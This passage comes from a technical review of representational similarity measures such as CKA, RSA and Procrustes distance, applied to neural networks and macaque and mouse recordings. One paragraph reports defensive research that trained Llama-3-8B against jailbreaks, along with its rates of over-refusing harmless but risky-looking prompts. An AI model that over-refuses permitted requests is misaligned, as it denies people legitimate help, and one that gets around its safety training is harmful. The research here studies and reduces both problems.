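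Debiased CKA can also be above zero for untrained networks. When Tang and colleagues gave seven of the models random weights, the debiased scores averaged 0.46, against 0.69 for the trained versions. Untrained networks receive the same texts and process them with similar architectures, so their responses are related. The expected score is zero when the rows are mismatched, and a shuffled control tests this.

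The bias can cause a different problem when CKA is the training objective. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) describes an attempt to train blocks of GPT-2 Small to match blocks of the larger GPT-2 Large. Plug-in CKA between the untrained small blocks and the trained large ones was already 0.98, which left almost nothing to improve, and performance on text hardly changed. Histograms of the Gram matrices for batches of 256 examples showed that the high values came from the diagonal, and the remedy was to switch to debiased CKA. In other experiments in the paper, debiased CKA did no better than plug-in CKA, and sometimes did worse.

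In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by lowering its CKA with another model on harmful requests, in batches of only four prompts. Replacing the plug-in estimator with the debiased one left the protection about the same. On a benchmark of harmless prompts that look risky, the change cut refusals from 67.9% to 1.6%, but 6.1% of the answers became gibberish.

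## Recording only some of the units: how identical systems come to look different

Debiased CKA leaves out the comparison of each input with itself, but its denominator still includes the comparison of each unit with itself. This makes the score too low when the units are only a sample from a larger population, as they are in any electrode recording, so two samples from the same population can look quite different.

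### Why the score is too low

For centered data, HSIC is also a sum over pairs of units, with one squared covariance per pair. In the numerator of CKA, each pair has one unit from X and one from Y, so no unit is paired with itself. In the denominator, both units come from the same system, and in a system of p units, p of the p² pairs match a unit with itself. A unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which is usually far larger than its covariance with any other unit.

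The size of the error depends on γ, the participation ratio of the full population. Suppose every unit has variance 1 and the squared covariance of two different units averages c². In a very large population of N units, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix sum to N and their squares sum to about N²c², so γ = 1/c². In a sample of p units, the average over all pairs is

$$\frac1p\cdot 1+\Big(1-\frac1p\Big)\frac1\gamma=\frac1\gamma\Big(1+\frac{\gamma-1}{p}\Big).$$

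The correct value is 1/γ, so the self-comparisons inflate it by the factor in brackets. Chun and colleagues derive the effect on the whole score:

$$\mathbb E[\text{debiased CKA}]\approx\frac{\mathrm{CKA}}{\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_1-1}{p_1}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\gamma_2-1}{p_2}\Big)}}.$$

The number of inputs n does not appear, so showing an animal more pictures does nothing to reduce this error.

Their simulation makes the loss easy to see. Each input is a list of 300 independent normal numbers, and each unit responds with a random weighted sum of them. Both systems draw their weights by the same rule, so the true CKA is 1 and γ is 300. With 200 units from each system, the factor is 1 + 299/200 = 2.495 on both sides, and debiased CKA comes to 1/2.495, or 0.40. Other sizes give the following scores:

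| Participation ratio γ, both systems | Units p, both systems | Expected debiased CKA if the true CKA is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 200 | 0.91 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.06 |
| 300 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 0.87 |
| 300 | 5,700 | 0.95 |

Plug-in CKA has both this error and the upward bias from comparing inputs with themselves, and the two partly cancel. With 200 inputs in the same simulation, the general formula of Chun and colleagues gives a plug-in CKA of about 0.62, which happens to be closer to the true value than the debiased score is.

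The formula assumes that all units vary equally. If half the population is silent, a sample of 200 contains only about 100 active units, and the score in the simulation would fall to 0.25.

### Correcting for missing units

The remedy is to skip the self-comparisons. Write K for the Gram matrix of X and K_α for the Gram matrix of unit α alone. The corrected self-term is then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_c(X,X)=\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\Big[\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K,K)-\sum_{\alpha=1}^{p}\mathrm{HSIC}_u(K_\alpha,K_\alpha)\Big],$$

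where HSIC_u is the estimator that already leaves out self-comparisons of inputs. Unit-corrected CKA uses this term for each system in the denominator. The numerator stays as it was, apart from division by p₁p₂ to turn its sum into an average.

Unlike debiased CKA, the result is not the cosine of an angle, so it can exceed 1. It is also undefined if one of the self-terms is negative. This happens with network A from the earlier example, whose two units are uncorrelated. Such failures should be rare with hundreds of inputs and units that share much of their variance.

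Some bias also remains because the score is a ratio. If several laboratories record the same area in different animals using different pictures, Chun and colleagues advise averaging the HSIC values first and then dividing once. This bias then shrinks as the number of recordings grows, whereas averaging the separate scores would preserve it.

They tested the estimator on public recordings from two macaques viewing about 20,000 photographs of objects. The electrodes, 1,046 in one animal and 960 in the other, covered three areas: V1, the intermediate area V4, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which responds to whole objects. They then split the electrodes from one area in one animal into two random groups. Both groups sample the same population, so the true CKA is 1. Because there were 2,000 images, plug-in and debiased CKA were nearly equal, but both were far below 1 when the groups had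 few electrodes. Unit-corrected CKA stayed close to 1 even for small groups.

Between the two monkeys, unit-corrected CKA was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. These values give a ceiling for judging artificial networks. IT matches late network layers less well than V1 matches early ones, but the two monkeys' IT areas are also less similar to each other. Relative to the scores between the monkeys, the networks match all three areas about equally well. The older estimators could not show this reliably because their scores for V4 and IT were still rising with the number of electrodes when all of them were in use.

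The correction also changed a result about object categories. The researchers compared one brain area's responses to two categories, such as two kinds of animal, so the electrodes served as the inputs and the images as the units. A low CKA suggests that the area represents the two categories separately. Debiased CKA was low even in V1, which would mean that the first cortical area already separates objects by meaning. Unit-corrected CKA was near 1 for every pair in V1. It was also near 1 in IT for pairs of artificial objects, where debiased CKA had again suggested separation. Under the corrected measure, natural objects separate earlier along the visual pathway than artificial ones.

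### Noise and uneven sampling

The split-electrode test is convincing about missing units, but it cannot detect every problem in a comparison between animals, such as noise that neighbouring units share. Many of an animal's neurons may fire more on trials when it is more alert, which adds covariance within that animal but not between animals. Xiong and colleagues show that this biases the self-terms but not the cross-term, and that recording more units or images does not help.

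Their solution needs two presentations of each image. For every pair of units, it takes the first unit's response from one presentation and the second unit's from the other, so the two responses never come from the same trial. If the noise is independent across units, a single presentation is enough.

Shared noise may explain part of the decline from V1 to IT. When Chun and colleagues compared repeated presentations of 100 images within one animal, the similarity was clearly lower in IT than in V1 or V4. If IT neurons share more noise from trial to trial, this would probably produce that pattern once the self-comparisons of units are removed. The same noise would also lower the similarity of 0.3 between animals.

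The correction also assumes that the electrodes sample the population at random. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes uniform from biased sampling. With uniform sampling, the error shrinks as units are added, and CKA approaches the value for the complete system. If some kinds of unit are more likely to be sampled, CKA converges to the value for a differently weighted system, and repeating the measurement does not correct this. In much of the visual cortex, neighbouring neurons have related functions, so a patch of electrodes oversamples some functions. Splitting the electrodes does not reveal the problem because both halves come from the same patches. In a second animal, the patches lie elsewhere, which could make two similar brains look less alike.

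### Does debiased CKA solve the problem of unit numbers?

Murphy and colleagues found that debiased CKA stays at zero for random tables of any width, and they presented it as a remedy for CKA's sensitivity to the number of units. Chun and colleagues object that this works only when the true similarity is zero. Their objection follows from the formula, in which missing units multiply the score by a factor below 1. A true similarity of zero stays at zero whatever the factor, so the test on random tables cannot detect this error.

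The objection weakens the main findings on brain recordings much less. Murphy and colleagues compared one recording of V1 with successive layers of a network whose units were all available. Missing units in V1 would shrink every layer's score by the same factor, so the order of the layers would not change. Their finding after debiasing, that V1 best matches early layers, therefore stands. The zero scores for MEG are less secure, because a large reduction could make a weak similarity indistinguishable from noise.

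Comparisons between brain regions are more vulnerable. If both regions had a participation ratio of 50, V1 (997 voxels) would score 98% of its true value against a fully observed layer, and the left fusiform face area (112 voxels) would score 83%. Debiased CKA would still favour the larger region, though much less than plug-in CKA does with noise.

It is unclear whether the unit correction is appropriate for these data. A scanner records every voxel in a region, so no units are missing when the aim is to compare voxel patterns. But each voxel pools the activity of many neurons. If the aim is to compare neurons, the voxels are not a random sample of them, and the correction cannot recover the information that pooling removed.

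### Networks whose units are all observed

A researcher can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network. The units are then the complete system, so the self-comparisons belong in its participation ratio. Chun and colleagues cover this case in their appendix, where they define the similarity of two inputs as an average over the layer's actual units. When comparing a recorded brain area with a complete layer, it therefore makes sense to correct for self-comparisons in the brain area but not in the network.

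If the correction is also applied to the layer, the result no longer describes the actual layer but a hypothetical, infinitely wide one from which the actual units are random draws. This could be useful for asking what an architecture tends to learn regardless of width. The assumption of random draws fits randomly initialized layers best, because their units are independent draws. It is harder to defend for a trained network, because training adjusts the units jointly.

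The correction can fail badly for two related networks. Take a layer with 512 units of equal variance and a participation ratio of 100, and compare it with a lightly fine-tuned copy. Debiased CKA is close to 1, as it should be. The unit-corrected version would treat the two sets of units as independent samples and give a score of about 1.24, because the numerator includes the pairing of each unit with its near-duplicate, while the denominator leaves out the pairing of each unit with itself. Fixing this would require removing the matching pairs from the numerator too, as Chun and colleagues do when they compare two trials of the same neurons.

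If a researcher keeps only a random subset of a layer's units to save memory, the correction is appropriate, because a larger population really exists. The researcher can also easily check the result against the full layer.

### Unstable eigenvectors

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* explains the same loss through the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix. Each eigenvector is a pattern over the inputs, and its eigenvalue gives the variance along that pattern. For Gram matrices with eigenvalues λᵢ and μₐ, CKA is

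$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sum_{i,a}\frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}}\;\frac{\mu_a}{\sqrt{\sum_b\mu_b^2}}\;M_{ia},$$

where M_ia is the squared overlap between eigenvector i of one system and eigenvector a of the other.

When few units are recorded, a sample eigenvector need not resemble the corresponding population eigenvector. In the simplest case, the population has one large eigenvalue and many equal small ones. If the large eigenvalue is above a threshold that depends on n/p, the leading sample eigenvector points roughly in the right direction. Below the threshold, it spreads over all the other directions, and its overlap with the true one is only about 1/n. This is called *delocalization* in random matrix theory. In neural data, where the eigenvalues decline gradually, the leading sample eigenvectors tend to stay close to the population ones, while the later ones mix with each other.

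For CKA, this account agrees with the one based on self-comparisons. Sampling distorts both eigenvalues and eigenvectors, but the two distortions cancel on average in the numerator, leaving only the denominator inflated. SVCCA has no eigenvalue weights to offset the mixing of eigenvectors, so correcting the denominator cannot help.

A method for recovering the population's score follows from this theory. The paper treats the artificial network as fully observed and the inputs as fixed, and works in three steps:

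1. Assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−1−δ), and choose the δ that best fits the sample eigenvalues.
2. From these eigenvalues and the numbers of inputs and units, calculate a matrix Q of expected overlaps between sample and population eigenvectors.
3. Find the population overlaps M̃, each between 0 and 1, for which QM̃ comes closest to the observed overlaps M.

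Only the leading overlaps can be recovered, because the later sample eigenvectors retain too little information. These overlaps contribute most to CKA, and the paper's version of SVCCA uses only the first ten components of each system. On simulated data with a true similarity of 1, the method gave values near 1 with about 20 units.

The paper then compared 20 of 103 recorded neurons from V2, the second visual area of macaques, with various models. The inferred similarities were consistently higher than the raw ones, as the theory predicts, but the true values for V2 are unknown, so this does not show that the inferred values are accurate. They also depend on the power law, and the method assumes that averaging over trials has removed most of the noise. Unit-corrected CKA needs no assumption about the eigenvalues, but the spectral method also covers SVCCA.

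Missing units can reverse an SVCCA ranking of models. In a constructed example with 200 inputs and 30 units, one model overlaps with the brain's first three eigenvectors and another with the next three. The second model has the higher true score, but the eigenvectors it overlaps with are less stable, so the first model scores higher in the sample. With CKA, the brain's self-term is the same for every fully observed model and cannot change their order, but chance variation in the numerator can.

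### When the order of growth matters

The earlier formula for unrelated random tables, 1/√((1 + n/p₁)(1 + n/p₂)), is also the plug-in score that Xiong and colleagues derive for two identical systems.

Both readings describe the same data, in which every unit responds to every input with an independent random number. If the number of inputs n is fixed and the number of units p grows, the diagonals of the two Gram matrices dominate, so the matrices become the same up to scale and CKA approaches 1. If p is fixed and n grows, the chance correlations between the systems vanish and CKA approaches 0. If n and p grow together, CKA approaches a value between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 when n and p are equal.

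Whether such systems are alike therefore depends on what the researcher treats as a sample. Debiased CKA gives zero because it generalizes to new inputs. Unit-corrected CKA has no meaningful value because its numerator and denominator both average zero.

Real representations are rarely this extreme. If the participation ratio levels off as inputs are added, CKA reaches the same value whether the number of units or the number of inputs goes to infinity first. If the ratio keeps growing in proportion to the number of inputs, the plug-in score approaches the population's value only if the number of units grows faster than that. HSIC converges to the same value in any order, provided each Gram matrix is divided by its number of units.

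### A distance that avoids the ratio

Because the trouble with CKA comes from its denominator, Xiong and colleagues study a measure without one, the centered kernel distance (CKD):

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)+\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y).$$

Each HSIC here is averaged over units, so that recording more units does not count as a larger response. Using the unit-corrected estimator for the first two terms and the debiased one for the third gives an unbiased estimate of CKD² with at least two units and at least four inputs.

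As with CKA, no estimator has this property for the squared Procrustes distance. For the two systems in the earlier proof, where each unit of the second matches the first with probability q, the true squared distance is 2 − 2√q, which is again not a polynomial in q.

The paper also bounds the variance of the CKD² estimate. With ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CKD}}^2\big)\le C\,\big(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2\big),$$

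where C depends on how extreme the units' responses can be. The number of dimensions along which the inputs vary does not affect the rate, so natural images need not require vastly larger samples than simple patterns. The estimate also becomes more precise as the two systems become more alike.

This bound suggests keeping the numbers of inputs and units similar, as far as is practical. With 10,000 images and 10 units per system, ε is 0.20 and more images barely reduce it, whereas 100 images and 100 units per system give an ε of 0.03. Results from trained image classifiers and the macaque recordings followed the predicted pattern. The proof gives C a very large numerical constant, so the bound is not useful as an error bar. For error bars, the paper recommends resampling inputs and units together, except when the distance is close to zero, because the procedure is unreliable there.

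The advice is less certain for CKA, whose variance changed erratically with n and p in the same tests. CKD was also better at recovering, from small samples, the order of distances among four networks and six brain recordings. But each measure was compared with its own order in the full data, so the result shows that CKD is more stable, but not whether its order is more meaningful.

CKD depends on scale, a serious limitation that the paper acknowledges. Doubling all responses in one system changes the distance even though the pattern is the same. Brain voltages and network activations have no common scale, so a researcher has to normalize them before a comparison makes sense. But estimating the scale from the sample brings back the kind of ratio that CKD was meant to avoid.

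### Procrustes distance with few inputs

Williams and colleagues left open how many inputs and units are needed to estimate their family of distances accurately. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*, answer this for inputs, treating the units as fixed. Having too few inputs makes systems look too similar. Procrustes distance uses the rotation that best aligns two systems, and with many units and few inputs, a rotation can fit chance patterns. The formula computes overlap as a sum of singular values, which are never negative, so chance correlations add up instead of canceling.

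The paper proves that the error in the squared distance, divided by p, shrinks at least as fast as p/√n, ignoring logarithms. It also constructs a case in which the error is proportional to √(p/n). Halving the error can therefore require four times as many inputs. If the number of units doubles, keeping the error constant requires between two and four times as many inputs.

As inputs are added, the Procrustes similarity of unrelated random tables falls much more slowly than their CKA. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is about 0.85√(p/n) for p units and n inputs, when n is well above p. With 40 units and 400 inputs, that is 0.27, while plug-in CKA would be 0.09. Lowering the score to 0.05 takes about 290 inputs per unit, compared with 19 for CKA.

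Pospisil and colleagues propose an estimator that reduces this bias. The sum of singular values equals the sum of the square roots of certain eigenvalues. That sum has no unbiased estimator, but the sums of the eigenvalues' integer powers do. The method therefore approximates the square root with a polynomial and uses its coefficients to combine the estimates of those power sums. The user sets a limit on the bias. A stricter limit increases the variance because it requires higher powers, which are harder to estimate. The bias limit is therefore a new hyperparameter, although its effect is explicit.

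They tried the method on recordings from the primary visual cortex of seven mice, which had seen 2,800 images twice. Because the data were so noisy, they kept only the 80 clearest neurons per animal and compared groups of 40. To test a true similarity of zero, they showed the two groups different images. With 400 images, the new estimator correctly gave about zero, while the plug-in estimate was too high. To test a true similarity of one, they compared the same neurons across repetitions. Here the plug-in estimate was better, and the new method's confidence intervals covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

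In a test on two ResNet-50 image classifiers, where a very large image sample supplied the true value, the plug-in estimate was also too high for small samples. The size of the overestimate depended on how quickly the eigenvalues declined. When many networks are compared using too few images, differences in effective dimensionality can therefore look like differences in similarity.

For two different groups of 40 neurons in the same mouse, the similarity estimated from all the images was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75. Pospisil and colleagues conclude that small populations in one brain region are only moderately similar. This is consistent with the split-electrode test in monkeys, where the true value was 1. The mouse analysis measures how similar two particular groups of 40 neurons are, so differences due to which neurons were in each group count as real, whereas the monkey analysis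 concerns the population from which both groups were drawn, so the same differences count as sampling error.

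## Centering, scaling and the influence of a few inputs

More inputs and units reduce the sampling errors in a similarity score, but they don't remove the effect of a large response that all inputs share. Suppose two systems have 100 units each, and every response is an independent random number with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The systems are unrelated, but without centering, the cosine between their Gram matrices is 0.998.

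Each off-diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the sum of 100 products that average 3 × 3 = 9. In both systems, these entries therefore have a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of about 44. Because the entries are nearly equal, the cosine between the two matrices is close to 1, at 900²/(900² + 44²) ≈ 0.998. Centering removes the mean of 900, after which debiased CKA averages zero and plug-in CKA is about 0.01 with 10,000 inputs.

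Smaller means also inflate uncentered alignment. Many networks use rectified units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a positive mean. If the values before rectification are independent standard normal numbers, two unrelated layers of 100 units have an uncentered alignment of 0.92.

### Four kinds of centering and scaling

Papers often say only that the data were "normalized", which can refer to any of the following operations.

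| Operation | What it does | Which measures it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Centering units | subtracts each column's mean from X | needed for CCA, SVCCA, linear CKA, Procrustes and optimal transport; no effect on Euclidean distances |
| Double-centering | replaces an n-by-n table K with HKH, whose rows and columns sum to zero | part of CKA with any kernel; optional in RSA |
| Standardizing units | centers each column and divides it by its standard deviation | needed for none; changes all of them except CCA and matched correlation |
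| Normalizing total size | divides the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm | needed for Procrustes and optimal transport distances if scale should not count; no effect on CCA or linear CKA |

For linear CKA, centering the units is equivalent to double-centering the Gram matrix, because (HX)(HX)ᵀ = HKH. With an RBF kernel, only double-centering has an effect, because subtracting a constant from a unit doesn't change the distances between inputs, which determine the kernel matrix. The debiased estimator includes its own version of double-centering, so it gives the same score whether or not the units were centered.

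Standardizing can change a result considerably. Suppose 99 uncorrelated units have a standard deviation of 1 and one more has a standard deviation of 10. That one unit accounts for half of the variance, and the participation ratio is 3.9. Standardizing raises the ratio to 100. The large unit then no longer dominates CKA, but units that are mostly noise count as much as the rest. The plug-in score for unrelated data also rises, because it increases with the participation ratio. Matched correlation, the companion score to the optimal transport distance, always standardizes the units because computing a correlation involves dividing by their standard deviations.

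Subtracting each *input's* mean across units, as correlation distance does, is a different operation. It can be useful in brain imaging, where a voxel pools many neurons and a general rise in activity may distort the distances. *When do measured representational distances reflect the neural representational geometry?* gives the conditions under which this mean has to be removed.

### RSA and CKA differ by a centering step

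RSA and CKA often give different numbers for the same data. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, traces much of the difference to centering. The squared Euclidean distance between inputs i and j follows from the Gram matrix:

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij}.$$

The term K_ii is constant along row i, and K_jj is constant down column j. Double-centering removes both, which leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor −2 appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, double-centering and cosine comparison is therefore exactly linear CKA. Williams notes that mathematicians working on other problems had published essentially the same result by 2013.

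Usual versions of RSA skip the double-centering. Networks A and D from the earlier example (D is A with unit 1 shrunk to a quarter) show how much omitting it matters. The last column of the table below compares two single-unit systems whose responses to three inputs are (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −2, 1).

| Comparison of squared distances | A and D | Three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Cosine after double-centering (linear CKA) | 0.47 | 0 |
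| Pearson correlation | −0.04 | −1 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | −1 |

Squared distances are never negative, so the cosine similarity between two tables of them cannot be negative, and it is usually well above zero. For three inputs in two dimensions, Williams finds that it cannot fall below 1/3, even if CKA is zero. Pearson correlation subtracts only the overall mean of each table, not the row and column means. In A and D, every input has the same total distance to the others, so both kinds of subtraction give the same result, and the Pearson score equals the debiased CKA of −0.04.

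The equivalence also holds for nonlinear kernels. An RBF kernel corresponds to distances that grow at first and then level off, as in topological RSA, a recent variant. The proof does not cover rank correlation, which many neuroscientists use.

Whether RSA should include centering is still open. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (Diedrichsen et al., 2020) uses the cosine because dissimilarities typically have no units, so a model can predict only their ratios or ranks. Centering destroys those ratios and removes a meaningful zero, since a distance of zero means that the system responds identically to two inputs. On the other hand, the uncentered score of 0.33 for maximally dissimilar systems is easy to misread. If an RSA study and a CKA study disagree, it makes sense to rule out this difference in preprocessing before looking for a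 difference between the networks.

### Moving part of the data far away

Centering removes what all inputs share but not a large response that only some inputs produce. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) analyzes how such a response affects linear CKA.

Take a centered representation X and make a copy. In the copy, leave a subset S containing a fraction ρ of the inputs in place, and shift the responses to all other inputs by a distance c in one direction. As c grows without limit, the CKA between X and the copy approaches

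$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\;\cdot\;\frac{\lVert \bar x_S\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert x\rVert^2}}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{d_X},$$

where x̄_S is the mean response over S, the denominator is the mean squared length of all responses, and d_X is the participation ratio of X. The direction of the shift does not matter. Once c is very large, practically all variance in the copy follows a single pattern over the inputs, namely which ones moved. CKA then measures how strongly X already varied along that pattern.

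If half the inputs stay in place, with a squared-norm ratio of 0.1 and a participation ratio of 25, the limit is 1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The limit would be zero if the two halves started with the same mean.

The formula gives the same value if S stands for the moved inputs instead, so it also covers a single outlier. If one of 10,000 inputs has an average squared length and moves very far, the limit is 5/9,999, or 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 responses are identical in the two representations.

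A single input has to move much farther than half the inputs do to lower the score by a similar amount. If X barely varies along the direction of the shift, moving half the inputs by twice the typical length of a response lowers the score to about 0.63. A single input among 10,000 has to move about 45 times the typical length to lower the score to 0.7, and about 100 times to lower it to 0.2. This distance grows with the square root of n, so a larger sample protects against moderate outliers, although the score's limit for extreme outliers is even lower.

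Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two 1,000-dimensional cubes and moved one cube away from the other. Linear CKA between the original and altered data quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel also fell, except at the smallest bandwidth they tried.

The next experiment used the last hidden layer of a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Moving the responses to one class in a direction that did not cross a linear classifier's boundaries reduced CKA to nearly zero, yet the same linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of the images correctly using either the original or the moved responses. Moving the response to just one image out of 10,000 also brought CKA close to zero, but it had to be moved much farther.

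### Networks trained to produce a chosen score

In these tests, the researchers edited the activations by hand. They also trained networks to reach chosen CKA values. Researchers often plot the CKA between every pair of layers in a network as a heatmap, called a CKA map. Davari and colleagues took trained CIFAR-10 classifiers and continued training them both to keep their original outputs and to match a target map.

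| Target | Accuracy, convolutional network | Accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 88.5% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 85.2% |

The convolutional network's map could even be made to resemble a Christmas tree or a sword, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. On corrupted versions of the test images, the original network averaged 66.0% accuracy, and the three altered convolutional networks in the table averaged between 65.5% and 66.0%. The transformer lost more accuracy when all its layers had to be dissimilar.

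The optimization did not prescribe how the activations should change. In the convolutional network with all layers similar, it moved a group of images from a single class away from the rest, much like the shift in the theorem. These experiments used the debiased estimator in minibatches, so debiasing does not prevent this effect, because a group of extreme inputs still dominates the comparisons between different inputs.

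The results show that behavior can't be inferred from CKA alone. The extra training did change the activations, so the results don't show that CKA measured them wrongly. They also don't show that ordinary training produces such extreme shifts. Davari and colleagues acknowledge that some of their transformations may not occur in many applications, and they are most concerned about downloaded models whose training history is unknown.

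### The images behind the "block structure"

A dominant group of inputs had already appeared in ordinary networks. Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep residual networks and found that the CKA maps of large networks contained a bright square, which marks a long run of consecutive layers with similar representations. They called it the block structure. It appeared in networks that were large relative to their training set, including smaller networks trained on less data.

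Inside the block, the first principal component explained most of the variance, and the layers passed it on almost unchanged. Removing this component nearly eliminated the block. But training the same architecture from another random initialization produced a block with little similarity to the old one.

*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) traced the component to a small group of test images whose projections onto it were orders of magnitude above the median. In one network these images had blue backgrounds, and in another network with the same architecture they had white ones. Solid blue images activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photographs did, while solid white images had much less effect. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

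Leaving out the most dominant 10% of the images made the block disappear in all three training runs examined, even though the layers and weights stayed the same. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

If 1% of the inputs produce responses 20 times as long as the others, all in the same direction, their squared length is 400 times the usual and they account for about 80% of the variance. If two layers share this pattern but respond to the other 99% of inputs in unrelated ways, and those other responses have a participation ratio of 50, the layers' CKA is still about 0.999. Extreme inputs therefore raise the score if both representations react to them and lower it if only one does, which is why the block is bright within a network and dark between networks.

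Nguyen and colleagues found that RBF and cosine kernels were also sensitive to the dominant images, though the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks.

The block reflects large activations that do exist, so it would be wrong to call it an artifact of CKA. The earlier study also showed that deleting some layers inside the block caused little loss of accuracy, which suggests that they were redundant. But the dominant component was not necessary for good performance. Penalizing any layer in which it exceeded 20% of the variance removed the block without reducing accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose slightly. Random color changes during training also weakened the block. A map with a block supports the claim that these layers share a strong response to certain images. Showing that they treat most images alike would require repeating the analysis without the dominant images.

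### Categories as groups of inputs

A group of images can dominate a similarity score even when no single image is extreme. If the inputs include dogs, cars and furniture, any competent classifier separates them, and that separation alone can produce a high score.

The effect of centering depends on the mix of inputs. A representation matrix can be written as X = M + W, where each row of M is the mean response to that input's category and W holds the individual deviations. Centering removes M entirely if all inputs come from one category, because every row of M is then the same, but if they come from several, it removes only the overall mean and leaves the differences between categories.

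Suppose ten equally distinct categories account for 30% of the variance in two networks, and the networks agree perfectly on them. The remaining 70%, spread over 200 dimensions, is unrelated across the networks. CKA is then

$$\frac{0.3^2/9}{0.3^2/9+0.7^2/200}\approx 0.80.$$

The ten category means span only nine dimensions, so their variance is concentrated and has a large effect on CKA. The same two networks would have a CKA of zero if the inputs all came from a single category.

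Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the machine learning conference ICLR, gave researchers a reason to exploit this with a contest to choose 1,000 images on which vision models would disagree as much as possible. The score was one minus the average CKA between models. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only dogs and their wild relatives. It started from 6,250 photographs of 118 breeds and seven wild species and scored 0.554, an average CKA of 0.446 across about 141 models.

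That number overstates the effect of restricting the category. The team computed the responses of 25 models and submitted the 1,000 dog images it found that gave the lowest CKA among them, rather than a random sample of dogs. The runner-up scored 0.550, so the margin was small. A fair test would compare random dog images with random mixed images, using the same models and the same n.

The team's workshop paper, *Dogs aren't Cars*, says that the restriction removes the categorical signal entirely. This seems too strong, because the restriction removes the broad differences between dogs and cars but leaves the finer ones between breeds. Many of these models were trained on ImageNet, a photo collection in which dog breeds are separate classes, so they have learned to tell the breeds apart.

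The same team won the opposite task, finding the 20 models with the highest average CKA. It had expected vision transformers to win, but *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that a set of mostly small convolutional networks scored 0.759, compared with 0.556 for the organizers' baseline. The team's explanation is that small models have too little capacity to develop idiosyncratic representations, so they share mainly what the task requires. This is plausible but untested, and a set of larger residual networks in the same entry scored almost as high, at 0.736, which is evidence against a simple version of the explanation.

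Measured similarity thus depends on the choice of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers usually measure similarity on one dataset at a time and that the result may not hold on another. It finds that the training objective drives how consistent similarity is across datasets. The same warning applies to RSA. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that high RSA scores are easy to obtain between two systems that classify objects, and contrasts these scores with evidence that the same kind of network fails to explain most psychological experiments on vision.

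### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

Two photographs with similar pixels often produce similar responses in the early layers of any network, trained or not. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and one with random weights. The networks' early layers had high CKA with one another, even though their filters looked very different and their features were not equally useful for classification.

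Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the similarity of the inputs as a confounder and regress it out. They compute a similarity table K⁰ from the raw inputs and subtract its best-fitting multiple from each network's table:

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}(K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

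For CKA they also remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction can create, then compare the adjusted tables as usual. Apart from that step, the method works like a partial correlation. If r_XY is the cosine between the tables of two networks, and r_X0 and r_Y0 are their cosines with the input table, the adjusted score is

$$\frac{r_{XY}-r_{X0}\,r_{Y0}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{X0}^2)(1-r_{Y0}^2)}}.$$

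Two networks with r_XY = 0.99 and cosines of 0.99 with the inputs get an adjusted score of 0.50. Two networks with r_XY = 0.95 and cosines of only 0.85 with the inputs get 0.82, so the adjustment gives the less similar pair the higher score.

This happened in practice. First-layer CKA was 0.99 between two image classifiers with heavy random noise added to their weights, but 0.95 between a pretrained classifier and its fine-tuned version. After the adjustment, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72. The comparison used only 20 images and the plug-in estimator, so the small number of inputs may also have inflated the original scores.

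In a larger test on the CIFAR-10 test images, Cui and colleagues compared a classifier pretrained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly above pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks, plain CKA identified either none or 28% of the pairs, depending on how the random networks were made, while adjusted CKA identified all of them. From the fifth block on, hardly any method identified any pairs, perhaps because the two datasets contain different classes or because deep layers do not depend on pixel similarity in a simple additive way.

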